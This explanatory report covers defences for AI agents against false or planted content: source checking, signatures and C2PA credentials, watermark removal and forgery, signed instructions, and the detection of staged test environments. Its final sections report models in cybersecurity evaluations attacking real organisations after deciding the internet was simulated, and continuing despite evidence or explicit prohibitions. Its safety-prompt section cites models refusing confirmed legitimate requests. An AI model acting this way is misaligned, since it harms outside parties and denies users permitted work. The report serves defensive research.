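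For other claims, the agent has to examine its sources. Zhu and colleagues tested two ways of doing this with DeerFlow. Without a defence, it endorsed the false conclusion in 60–76% of reports, depending on the model. Adding an instruction to find independent support for every important claim reduced the range to 37–57%, while having a second agent check the finished report claim by claim reduced it to 20–58%. Using both gave 15–62%, and with one model the combination did worse than either defence alone. The checking agent searched the same polluted material as the first, so it could find the planted documents again and count them as confirmation.

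Checking whether the evidence supports the conclusion would help against posts that are true but misleading. Hu and colleagues built a monitor that issues a warning when a set of posts strongly suggests a claim but no single post establishes it. When models received the warning and could also answer "uncertain", the share of claims they judged correctly rose by 5.6 to 29.0 percentage points. Much of that gain may come from a general reluctance to accept claims. The test contained 158 rumours and 80 true claims, so a model that accepted nothing would have been right 66.4% of the time, and the models with the monitor reached 76.8% at best. The monitor also found no single post that established the claim in 61% of the post sets written for true claims. Many true conclusions depend on combining two facts, and the monitor cannot yet check those.

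Corrections reduce acceptance of a false claim after it has spread, but they don't eliminate it. Yu and colleagues report that, at best, corrections in the simulated networks lowered acceptance from 84.4% to 27.8%. Refuting the specific claim worked better than general advice to be careful, but it requires someone to first discover the claim and find out the truth.

An agent can also check information before acting on it, which matters most when the action is hard to undo. A general warning is a crude way to encourage this. In tests by Kanaan and colleagues, a short warning about misinformation lowered Gemini 3.6 Flash's harmful actions from 29% to 7%, but it also lowered the share of genuine requests the model carried out from 89% to 48%. Training two of the smaller models on false and genuine notices reduced their harmful actions on real scams from 78% to 27% and from 87% to 16%. When the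 researchers did not first ask for a credibility rating, the trained models still acted on 71% and 44% of the scams.

Safety rules in the prompt have a similar limit. On the Chinese tasks in *Multimodal-SEA*, such rules cut the attack success rate against GPT-5.6 Sol from 34.8% to 10.8%, but the share of forged items the model failed to identify rose from 50.4% to 63.5%. The model became more reluctant to pay but no better at recognising fraud. Reluctance also harms honest users. Claude Opus 5, which resisted the most attacks, refused 32.1% of legitimate requests even though checks had confirmed them.

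A more selective rule would specify where the confirmation must come from. Before an agent pays for the family trip, it could call the spouse on the number already in the user's contacts and ignore any number, app or website that arrived with the request. A fraudster who can forge brochures would still have to break into a second system to change the contact entry. Ordinary software can enforce this rule because checking where a phone number came from doesn't require judging how convincing the story is. The rule offers less protection with a new plumber or an unfamiliar shop, because the user has no earlier record of them and every available contact detail may come from the person who wants to be paid.

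## Proving where an input came from

The phone number in the user's contacts protects against a fraudster because the agent had it before the fraudster wrote. For most inputs, an agent has no earlier record to compare against, but a sender can attach proof of origin, usually a digital signature, that ordinary software can check.

### What a signature proves

Suppose a watchmaker wants shops and their customers to know that a product photo is its own. It creates two mathematically linked numbers, a private key that it keeps secret and a public key that it publishes. Then:

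1. The watchmaker's software computes a hash of the photo, a short number that depends on every byte of the file. SHA-256, a common method, gives 256 bits for a file of any size.
2. The software combines the hash with the private key. The result is the signature, which travels with the photo.
3. The recipient's software computes the hash of the file it received, then uses the public key to check that the signature fits this hash.

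Anyone with the public key can check a signature, but only someone with the private key can produce one that passes. A forger who wants to reuse a signature needs a different photo with the same hash. Changing one colour value from 120 to 121 flips about half the bits of the hash in no useful pattern, so the forger has no gradient to follow and can only guess. Finding a match would take about 4 × 10⁵¹ years at a billion billion guesses a second. No defence in the earlier sections is nearly this strong, but a signature protects something much narrower than a model's judgement.

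A successful check shows that somebody with the private key signed exactly these bytes. To conclude that the photo comes from the watchmaker, the recipient must also assume that the public key belongs to the watchmaker, that nobody has stolen the private key, and that the watchmaker's software signs only what the company wants it to sign.

Certificates help establish whose key it is. A certificate is a statement, signed by an organisation called a certificate authority, that a public key belongs to a named holder. Authorities can vouch for other authorities, and the recipient's software follows the chain until it reaches one on its own list of trusted authorities. Anyone who can edit that list can make any signature pass. An authority can revoke a certificate, for instance after the holder's private key is stolen, but this only helps if news of the revocation reaches the recipient's software.

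### What a browser's padlock shows

Browsers use certificates to protect connections to websites. In the simplified explanation given by heise online's *Photo news*, the padlock means that the connection is encrypted and the address leads to the right server. If an agent fetches a shop's page over such a connection, nobody on the network between them can add a review to the page.

The certificate behind a browser's padlock only has to match the site's address, so the people who imitated DeBank could have obtained a valid one for their own address. The padlock therefore doesn't show that whoever runs the site is honest. The connection also protects the page only in transit. Both ends share the keys, so either could have produced the same data, and a saved copy doesn't prove to anyone else where the page came from. An agent that passes the text to a second agent therefore passes on no proof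 of its origin.

### A photograph from camera to viewer

The Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA) publishes a standard, Content Credentials, that attaches proof of a file's origin to the file itself. A camera that supports the standard writes assertions, which are statements about the picture, such as the camera's details and the location. One assertion, the hard binding, holds a hash of the picture. The camera lists the assertions in a claim, signs the claim, and embeds the whole package, called a manifest, in the image file.

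Any later change to the pixels, even an honest crop, breaks the match with the hash. Editing software that supports the standard therefore adds a new manifest with a new hash and its own signature. C2PA's *Use of Content Credentials to Identify Synthetic and Non-Synthetic Content* (July 2026), a white paper based on version 2.4 of the specification, describes what such a manifest contains. The manifest begins with an "opened" action that refers to the earlier picture, then lists the edits, each of which can be labeled as made by a person or an AI model. The software also checks the earlier manifest and records the result.

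Only the newest hash matches the file that a viewer receives, so a viewer without the original has to trust the software that wrote the editing history.

The viewer's software, called a validator, checks the newest signature, compares the hash with the file, and traces the certificate back to C2PA's list of trusted authorities. C2PA requires the maker of a camera or program to pass a conformance and security evaluation before getting a certificate. The certificate identifies the product, so a valid credential on a watch photo may show which model of camera took it without showing who was holding the camera. Slides from C2PA (2024) summarise this policy as "The How not the Who", and a separate group works on credentials for people and organisations.

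Certificates expire, so a validator also needs to know when the camera signed the picture. C2PA (2025) recommends a time-stamp signed by another trusted authority. Getting one normally requires an internet connection, but software can add the time-stamp later if the certificate is still valid. In February 2026, the software company Camera Bits said most cameras that sign pictures lacked trusted time-stamps, according to PetaPixel's *Photo Mechanic to Support C2PA, Giving Photographers Proof of Authorship* (2026).

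Adoption is growing, but the published figures mostly count supporters. C2PA's *A New Implementation Guide for Content Credentials* (2026) reports that the organisation has more than 500 members and 6,000 affiliates. TikTok had labelled over 3 billion items as AI-generated by July 2026, but according to the Linux Foundation's *C2PA Welcomes TikTok to Steering Committee* (2026), it did so through a mixture of credentials, watermarks and labels that creators add themselves. None of these figures measures the share of online pictures that have a valid credential.

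The Content Authenticity Initiative's *The State of Content Authenticity in 2026* reports that Google's Pixel 10 phone supports the standard. Stout reports in *Sony Camera Verify now widely available* that, as of December 2026, Leica builds signing into several models, Canon has offered it to news organisations since May, and Sony has just opened its service to individual photographers, who pay $24.99 a year for the licence. Fujifilm and Panasonic back the standard but have not released anything.

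### Lost credentials

The easiest way to defeat a credential is to remove it. Its manifest is metadata, so many websites discard it when they recompress an upload, and a screenshot never contains it. TV Tech's *The AI Dilemma* raises doubts about whether credentials survive broadcasting, where a clip passes through many systems between the camera and the screen.

C2PA's remedy for a lost manifest is a soft binding, either an invisible watermark in the picture or a fingerprint computed from its content, which software can use to look up the manifest in an online repository. A fingerprint must still match after the picture is resized or compressed, so it has to tolerate small changes. The altered watch photo in Zhang and colleagues' study would probably still match the original's fingerprint, and a system that treated the recovered manifest as proof that the photo was unaltered would accept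 the attacker's version.

An agent should be more suspicious of a missing credential when more honest people use credentials. Suppose half of the pictures it meets are fake, and no fake has a valid credential. If 2% of genuine pictures have one, a picture without one has a 50.5% chance of being fake, so the absence is almost no evidence. If 90% have one, the chance is 91%. Wider adoption therefore makes the check more useful, but it also brings more suspicion on honest people whose cameras can't sign pictures. The World Privacy Forum has warned about this effect.

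### Genuine cameras, false pictures

A camera that signs its photos will sign whatever its sensor records. Somebody can photograph a generated picture on a good screen and get a valid signature without stealing the camera's keys. A viewer who infers from the signature that the scene was real would be mistaken.

Sony's cameras record depth at the moment of exposure so that a photo of a flat screen or print can be detected. According to Stout, the check is inconclusive in some conditions. Even when it works, it establishes only that something three-dimensional was in front of the lens, so a staged scene with actors would pass. Sony's *Camera Authenticity Solution* includes a note that the service does not verify whether claims about what a photo shows are true.

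Nikon's problems in 2025 came from the software in its Z6 III camera. On 27 August the company released firmware that let the Z6 III sign pictures. Eight days later, PetaPixel's *Nikon Z6 III’s C2PA Functionality Has a Significant Security Vulnerability* (2025) described how the photographer Adam Horshack had made the camera sign a picture it had not taken. He inserted a memory card from another camera, which held an image of the words "Hacked by Horshack!". The Z6 III's multiple-exposure mode can combine a stored image with a new one, so Horshack selected the image on the card and took the second exposure with the lens cap on. The black frame added nothing, so the result was the stored image with Nikon's signature. It passed the Content Authenticity Initiative's online checker.

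Nikon suspended the service and then announced that it would revoke every certificate it had issued. Nikon Rumors' *Nikon sent out a new notice* explains that fixing the firmware would stop new forgeries, but forgeries already signed would still pass verification. Revocation could not separate these from genuine pictures signed with the same certificates, so it invalidated both. It also depended on other people's software, and heise online reported that some checking sites went on accepting the forgeries. In December 2026, more than a year later, the service had still not returned.

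In this case, the camera's software didn't distinguish between light from the lens and data from a card, so nobody had to break the cryptography or steal a key. A stolen key would be worse, because the thief could sign any file without the camera, and nobody would have a reason to revoke the certificate until someone noticed.

### Marking what is generated

Cameras that sign their pictures mark genuine images, while watermarks mark generated ones. In Google's SynthID-Image, one network adds a faint pattern to each picture that the company's image generators produce, and a second network is trained to detect it. A manifest can also label a picture as generated, but the watermark is part of the pixels, so it should survive when the metadata is lost.

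*SynthID-Image* (2025) describes two aims an attacker may have. The attacker may want to remove the watermark to hide that a picture was generated, or forge it on a picture that wasn't. The detector is a neural network, so both are adversarial attacks on it. An attacker can also have another image generator redraw the picture, which may remove the watermark.

Recent results suggest that removing watermarks is practical. In *MarkNull* (2026), researchers attacked 20 pictures from Google's Imagen 3 and then asked Gemini whether each one had a SynthID watermark. The watermark resisted one of the attacks but failed badly against the more advanced ones. Twenty pictures are too few for a precise rate, and the researchers had to rely on Gemini's answers because Google has not published the detector. *Watermarks Attack Watermarks* (2026) describes adding a second watermark with an existing tool,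 which takes no special skill. This can make the first watermark undetectable, and whoever added the second can then plausibly claim to have made the picture.

Attackers can also forge watermarks, at least for some methods. The survey *Secure and Robust Watermarking for AI-generated Images* (2025) covers several ways to copy a watermark onto an unmarked picture, including one that needs only a single marked sample. An attacker could use these techniques to discredit a genuine news photograph by making it test as AI-generated.

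A detected watermark is fairly good evidence that a careless user generated a picture with AI, but weak evidence when someone has a motive to make a real picture look AI-generated. A missing watermark is even weaker evidence that a picture is real, because people can generate pictures with an openly available model and skip the watermarking step.

Article 50(2) of the EU's AI Act requires providers, the companies that supply generative systems, to mark synthetic audio, images, video and text in a machine-readable format. According to Lewis Silkin (2026), systems placed on the market from 2 August 2026 had to comply at once, and older ones had until 2 December 2026. An amending law, Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, set the later date. Cobalt reports that this law took effect on 27 July.

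Article 50(4) separately requires deployers, who use the systems, to label deepfakes and AI-generated text on matters of public interest. ComplianceHub.Wiki describes an exception for text that a person has reviewed and takes editorial responsibility for. According to Ropes & Gray, fines can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. The European Commission finalised a voluntary code of practice on 10 June 2026, and companies that sign it can use it to demonstrate compliance. The Commission's guidelines followed on 20 July (Goodwin, *Not Delayed, Not Deferred*, 2026).

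These duties should make ordinary generated content easier to recognise. They will do less about fraud, because a fraudster can strip the mark, plain text pasted into a review form carries no metadata, and false reviews written by people don't have to be labelled.

### Signed instructions

Signatures can also protect instructions. If the user's device signs each request, someone who plants a review can't forge a request from the user. But the check has to happen in software outside the model. If that software only adds "signature valid" to the context, the model just receives more text, which an attacker could also type.

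Developers have proposed several such systems since late 2025, and the main difference between them is what the software does after the check. *A2AS* (2025) attaches a hash to each prompt, computed from its content, origin and metadata. Software checks the hash before the model runs, and the developer decides whether to reject a prompt that fails. (In any scheme of this kind, the hash identifies a sender only if computing it takes a secret. Anybody can compute a plain hash of their own text.)

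In *Prompt Fencing* (2025), a gateway verifies a signature on each part of the prompt and rejects prompts with missing or invalid signatures. The model then receives the parts in marked sections, with an explanation of what the markers mean. The gateway can reliably establish who supplied each part, but it can't ensure that the model follows the markers. The prototype relies on the explanation in the prompt for that, so it has the same weakness as spotlighting.

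Checking a request before acting on it is safer. *Large Language Models for Cyber Security* (2025) describes a design called Encrypted Prompt, which attaches an encrypted record of the current permissions to the user's request. Whenever the model asks to call another program, the server checks this record first. *Verifiable Manifest Signing and Transparency Enforcement for Secure MCP-Based LLM Pipelines* (2026) applies the idea to the Model Context Protocol, a common way of connecting models to tools. Its software treats the model's output as a proposal, refuses to sign requests that have expired or break a policy, and rejects invalid signatures. The paper's description of its experiments still has the placeholder "specify actual scheme" where it should name the signature method, which casts doubt on its measurements.

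Rajagopalan and Rao (2026), in *Protecting Context and Prompts*, combine signed prompts with a hash chain, a log in which each entry includes the hash of the one before. Changing an old entry breaks every later link, so nobody can secretly alter the record of what the agent has read. They report detecting 100% of attacks in six categories with no false alarms, but they tested representative examples, so this result is only weak evidence about attackers who adapt. They also claim that even a hostile agent cannot break an organisation's policies, and they support this with proofs, which are stronger evidence than the tests.

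For the shopping agent, the user might sign an order for one watch at no more than $100, valid today, with a number that works only once. The payment software checks all of this before it releases any money. No review can raise the limit, and a thief who copies the order can't use it a second time. A seller can still get the agent to buy a poor $50 watch, because the order allows it.

The agent must also have no access to the signing key. If the model can get any order signed on request, an attacker who fools the model gets a genuine signature on a false order, as Horshack did with the camera. Once the signed request is inside the agent, something like CaMeL's records must keep it separate from untrusted text that arrives later.

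### What origin cannot settle

C2PA acknowledges that its standard does not establish whether the recorded information is true. If a seller signs a false claim about a watch's battery, the signature may still help a cheated buyer show what the seller claimed, provided the certificate can be traced to someone the buyer can find.

Knowing which server sent a web page also doesn't show who wrote each part of it. A shop's server sends its own prices and strangers' reviews over the same secure connection, so an agent that trusts everything from the shop's address also trusts what the strangers wrote. EchoLeak exploited a similar confusion by sending stolen data out through an address that was approved because it belonged to Microsoft. Reviewers could sign their reviews, but each signature would identify only an account, and a dishonest seller can open many accounts.

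Most of what people want an assistant to read, such as repair advice on a forum, a plumber's price list or an old manual, has no digital signature. An agent can still require a signature before it pays a bill or changes a password, and read unsigned pages for everything else, provided that nothing on those pages can trigger either action.

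## Whether a system can tell a real environment from a staged one

The stronger defences described so far rely on something the attacker cannot alter, such as the user's contact list, a list of trusted keys or the software that checks them. Suppose instead that one party, the controller, supplies everything a shopping agent receives: the shop's pages, the bank's replies, the user's messages and the time of day. Developers do this when they test an agent in a made-up shop where no money moves. A fraudster who did the same could mislead the agent about almost anything.

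### Why no test on the inputs settles it

The argument that the agent cannot detect a perfect staging runs as follows:

1. Whatever the agent concludes depends on its starting state (its weights and stored data), its own random choices and the inputs it has received.
2. It starts in the same state, and chooses at random in the same way, whether the environment is real or staged.
3. The controller can answer each of the agent's actions with the inputs that the real world would have returned, with the same probabilities.
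4. The agent therefore reaches every conclusion with the same probability in both environments, including the conclusion that its environment is staged.

Active checking doesn't help, because the reply to any query is another input from the controller.

A real controller copies the world imperfectly, so the useful form of the argument is statistical. For any test the agent might run,

P(test says "staged" | staged) − P(test says "staged" | real) ≤ TV,

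where TV is the total variation distance, met earlier in the argument about planted instructions, between everything the agent receives in the two environments. The bound holds because TV limits the difference in probability for every event, including a "staged" verdict. If TV is 0.1, a test that wrongly flags 5% of real sessions can flag at most 15% of staged ones.

Total variation distance (TV) covers a whole session, so the controller's small mistakes add up over many replies, just as an attacker's chances of success add up over many attempts. If the staged environment is a perfect copy of the real one, nothing the agent sees gives it reason to change its initial estimate of the chance that it is in a test. For example, if nine in ten of its sessions are tests, it should keep that estimate at 90%.

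Philosophers discuss a similar case, a brain in a vat that receives the signals a body would send. Hilary Putnam argued in *Reason, Truth and History* (1981) that a brain that had always lived this way could not truly think "I am a brain in a vat", because its word "vat" would not refer to real vats. David Chalmers argues in *Reality+* (2022) that people in a lifelong simulation would be mostly right about their surroundings, since their tables would be real objects made of computation. Neither argument gives the brain a way to test whether it is in a vat. Both also apply better to a lifelong illusion than to a language model in a staged environment. The model learned the word "bank" from text about real banks before anyone connected it to a fake one, so if it concludes that the fake bank it paid is real, it is wrong.

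### What a controller cannot copy

Staging a consistent world takes a lot of work. In *Evaluating Whether GPT-6 Astra Performs Unsanctioned Supply-Chain Attacks* (2026), Souly, Fronsdal and colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) had a second language model write the result of every command that Astra ran. They gave this model tools for values it got wrong, such as hashes, warned it about its earlier mistakes, and told it to replace a reply when Astra identified an error. Astra still found genuine faults, including a bug in the code of a simulated CAPTCHA. It also reported faults that did not exist. For example, it called a hash fake because it counted 63 characters, but the hash had the correct 64.

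Such false alarms reduce a test's advantage. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) found in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* that, in related AISI tests, Astra called its tool results fabricated in 89% of runs, compared with 24% for GPT-5.6 Sol and under 10% for the other models. The results were in fact fabricated, but the 89% figure would show that Astra can tell fabricated results from genuine ones only if it called genuine results fabricated much less often.

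There are some replies the controller cannot fake. If the agent's maker has already stored the bank's public key in the agent, the agent can generate a random number and ask the bank to sign it. A controller without the bank's private key cannot forge the signature in any practical amount of time, and an old signature won't match the new number. The agent can therefore tell the staged reply from a real one. A controller with unlimited computing power could defeat this test by working out the private key, but every real controller has limits.

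A controller with limited computing power also can't always answer as quickly as the real service would. If the real service solves a problem in a second and the controller's machines need an hour, the system can tell from the delay that the environment is staged.

### Relayed traffic and altered memory

A controller connected to the real world can pass both tests by forwarding the agent's random number to the real bank, returning the signed reply, and letting the real service do the calculation. It can then alter anything the signature doesn't cover. If the bank signs only the random number, the controller can put a false balance beside a genuine signature. The bank therefore has to sign the number and the balance together, or the bank and the agent have to protect the whole exchange with a key only they hold. Even then, the controller can delay or block those messages and stage everything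 else the agent sees.

Real material also makes a staged environment more convincing. *Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds* (2026) describes tests in which the model writes new replies to real users' conversations, with identifying details removed. Models showed awareness of a test about as often as they did in ordinary traffic.

Even a well-designed signature check fails if the controller also runs the agent's computer. The controller can swap the bank's public key for its own, make the checking software report success, or stop the agent's clock while the controller's slow machines finish the calculation. It can also edit the agent's memory. In the Astra study, after Astra identified a mistake, the model playing the environment could return the run to an earlier point, removing the discovery from Astra's context. Järviniemi and colleagues rewrote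 a model's summary of its earlier work and let the model continue from the altered version.

One of their staged runs shows how a sound test can fail this way. Mythos 5 received a report of a valid certificate chain. It concluded that it had reached the real GitHub, a website where programmers share code, because a test environment could not have GitHub's key. The key is indeed hard to obtain, but no software had checked a certificate, and another language model had written the tool's "result". In another excerpt, Opus 5 considered whether the check's "ok" was made up.

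### Where a root of trust has to come from

To defeat the controller, the agent needs a root of trust, something it can rely on without checking it through the channel it doubts. An authentic public key installed beforehand, or a secret already shared with the bank, is enough against someone who controls only the network. If someone controls the agent's computer, the check has to run on other hardware, such as the user's phone, and that hardware has to decide whether the payment goes ahead. If it only reported the result to the model, the report would pass through the controller's computer, and the controller could change it.

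The agent can't establish a root of trust through the channel it doubts. The controller could have written a message reading "I am your bank, and this is my public key" and supplied its own key. A longer exchange doesn't help if the real bank relies only on knowledge and abilities that the controller also has, because the controller can follow the same steps and be just as convincing. Two strangers can agree on an encryption key over an open line without an eavesdropper learning it, but each knows only that it shares the key with whoever is at the other end. Asking more sources doesn't help when one party may have written them all.

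A model under test usually has no such defence, because its developer controls the inputs and the computer and installed any keys the model's software holds.

### How often models recognise tests

In practice, most tests are far from perfect copies of real use. In 2025, Joe Needham and colleagues asked nine leading models to sort 1,000 transcripts into tests and real use. According to *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026), the models reached an AUROC of up to 0.83 overall and 0.95 on agent transcripts. AUROC is the probability that a model gives a randomly chosen test transcript a higher "test" score than a randomly chosen transcript of real use, so guessing gives 0.5.

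Li and colleagues ran a newer version with 12 models and 746 transcripts, 413 of them from tests. For each transcript, a model answered up to five questions, such as whether the exchange served a practical task or measured performance. AUROC scores ranged from 0.76 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Haiku 4.5 to 0.89 for Claude Opus 4.6. An AUROC of 0.89 requires a total variation distance of at least 0.53 between the test and real-use transcripts, so these tests look very different from the real use they were compared with.

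Some of that difference has little to do with whether a transcript is a test. Chats make up 76% of the test transcripts but 56% of the real ones, so a judge that labelled every chat a test and everything else real would score 0.60. In a side experiment, the model that wrote a real-use transcript accounted for 11.25% of the variation in scores, and all six judges found Claude Opus 4.5's transcripts the most realistic. The real transcripts also came from public collections, which may not resemble any company's actual traffic.

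In Järviniemi and colleagues' staged tests, Mythos 5 mentioned in 2% of runs that it might be in a test of its alignment (whether it behaves as its developers intend), but gave that as a purpose in 45% of its answers when asked afterwards. Asking also prompts a model to consider a possibility it might not raise itself. Counting mentions, however, can miss cases, since a model may respond to signs of a test without writing about them. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) discusses a model that researchers trained to add type hints, a kind of label, to its Python code only during tests, so the hints can reveal recognition that its written reasoning leaves out. In *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026), a simple classifier reading the internal signals of six models separated test prompts from real ones with an AUROC above 0.7 for each model, where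 0.5 is chance.

Unrealistic images do not always raise suspicion. *SayDo* (2026) tested models that control robots using simulated camera images. In dangerous tasks where their reasoning was visible, the models suspected a test in 19% of cases when they gave a single answer, but in 6% when they alternated between acting and receiving new images. They rarely mentioned that the environment was simulated, although the images were not photorealistic.

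Even if a staged environment is perfectly realistic, the task itself may be a clue that it is a test. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026) points out that many risks arise only in high-stakes jobs that models probably don't yet do. A model given such a job could reasonably suspect a test before examining any details of the environment.

### Real organisations reached during tests

In 2026, several models made the opposite mistake and treated real organisations as part of a test. On 30 July, Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* disclosed three incidents found among 141,006 test runs. The company's September report, *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, added a fourth. In each, a Claude model had to find a piece of secret information on a fictional organisation's computers. Anthropic had told the models they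 were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration mistake left them connected to the internet. The prompts didn't specify which systems belonged to the exercise.

| Model | What it saw | What it concluded | How it ended |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7, four runs | A working website whose company had almost the same name as the fictional target, with records of real users | The company was real but part of the exercise | No run stopped because the company was real |
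| Claude Mythos 5 | Genuine certificates, a public website's defences against bots, and a 2026 date | The internet was simulated | The session timed out |
| An internal research model | Genuine certificates, but also a missing public file store and replies that seemed too fast | The internet was a sealed replica; later, one company was real | It stopped attacking that company |
| An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | Other people's machines, after its own target became unreachable | The machines belonged to the exercise | It tried eight times to give up, but the command failed, and it continued until its budget ran out |

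The models had good reason to start from the wrong assumption, since the false statement came from the operator, the party they are trained to trust. Their handling of later evidence is harder to excuse. Mythos 5 wrote that its plan would be "NOT okay" on the real internet, then decided that the internet was simulated, citing certificate authorities it did not recognise and a date in 2026. A model in real use will also see dates later than its training text, so the date was poor evidence of a simulation.

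Anthropic then showed separate copies of Mythos 5 the tool results from the incident one at a time. The copies judged that 79% of the results came from real systems. During the incident, the model had clearly interpreted only about 1% as signs of the real internet, described 72% as part of the simulation, and not addressed the question for the rest. The comparison somewhat overstates the bias, because the copies did not have the operator's statement, and a good simulation would also produce results that look real individually. It still shows that the inputs contained signs of a real environment that the model could recognise.

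Recognising signs that its environment was real did not reliably change Mythos 5's actions. Anthropic replayed the point where the model committed to its plan and added evidence that the internet was real. The share of replays in which the model said the internet was or might be real rose from about 11% to 88%, but the share in which it went ahead stayed at about 45%. When the added evidence was a line stating outright that the host was live on the public internet, the model dropped the original plan every time, though in 22% of those replays it looked for a simulated way to carry it out.

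By contrast, Opus 4.7 correctly identified a real environment but was wrong about whose permission it had. In answers to follow-up questions, it called the company real 89% of the time and claimed to be authorised 75% of the time. Adding a record of the company's long history made no difference, but adding a notice that access was forbidden reduced the share of replays in which it was active on the company's website from about 69% to 23%.

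In July, Anthropic had described the incidents as closer to an operational failure and noted that the internal model, its newest, had stopped when it recognised a real company. In its September report, Anthropic withdrew much of that reassurance, writing that it should not have drawn such strong conclusions about the models' beliefs from their statements. When Anthropic replayed the moment at which the internal model had stopped, the model stopped within ten actions in only 5.5% of replays. Anthropic has also arranged for METR, an independent evaluation organisation, to investigate.

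A separate incident at AISI shows that the operator's false statement was not the only cause. According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), AISI had deliberately given Mythos 5 internet access. The model still treated the real maintainer of a software project as a simulated character. One of its reasons was that the project contained an instruction file for AI coding assistants. Järviniemi and colleagues object that human programmers use such files too, so the file is not evidence either way. Every clearly invalid reason they found in any model's answers supported the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated.

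Researchers also added facts to Mythos 5's summary of its work to show that the maintainer was a real outsider. After about four additions, the model usually said, when asked, that continuing would harm a real person and was out of scope. But when it resumed the task instead of being asked, it continued the attack in every sample, even with 16 additions. Adding a section that explicitly forbade the attack still failed to stop it in 3 of 25 samples.

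These follow-up experiments were also staged, because repeating the incidents on real organisations would have been irresponsible. In Anthropic's simulated version, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in 82% of 150 runs, compared with 31% for Opus 5 and 33% for Mythos 5.1. The two newer models did so only after correctly stating that the environment was simulated. To learn how they would behave in a real environment, Anthropic needs a simulation that even a careful model would take for real, which the company says is difficult to build.
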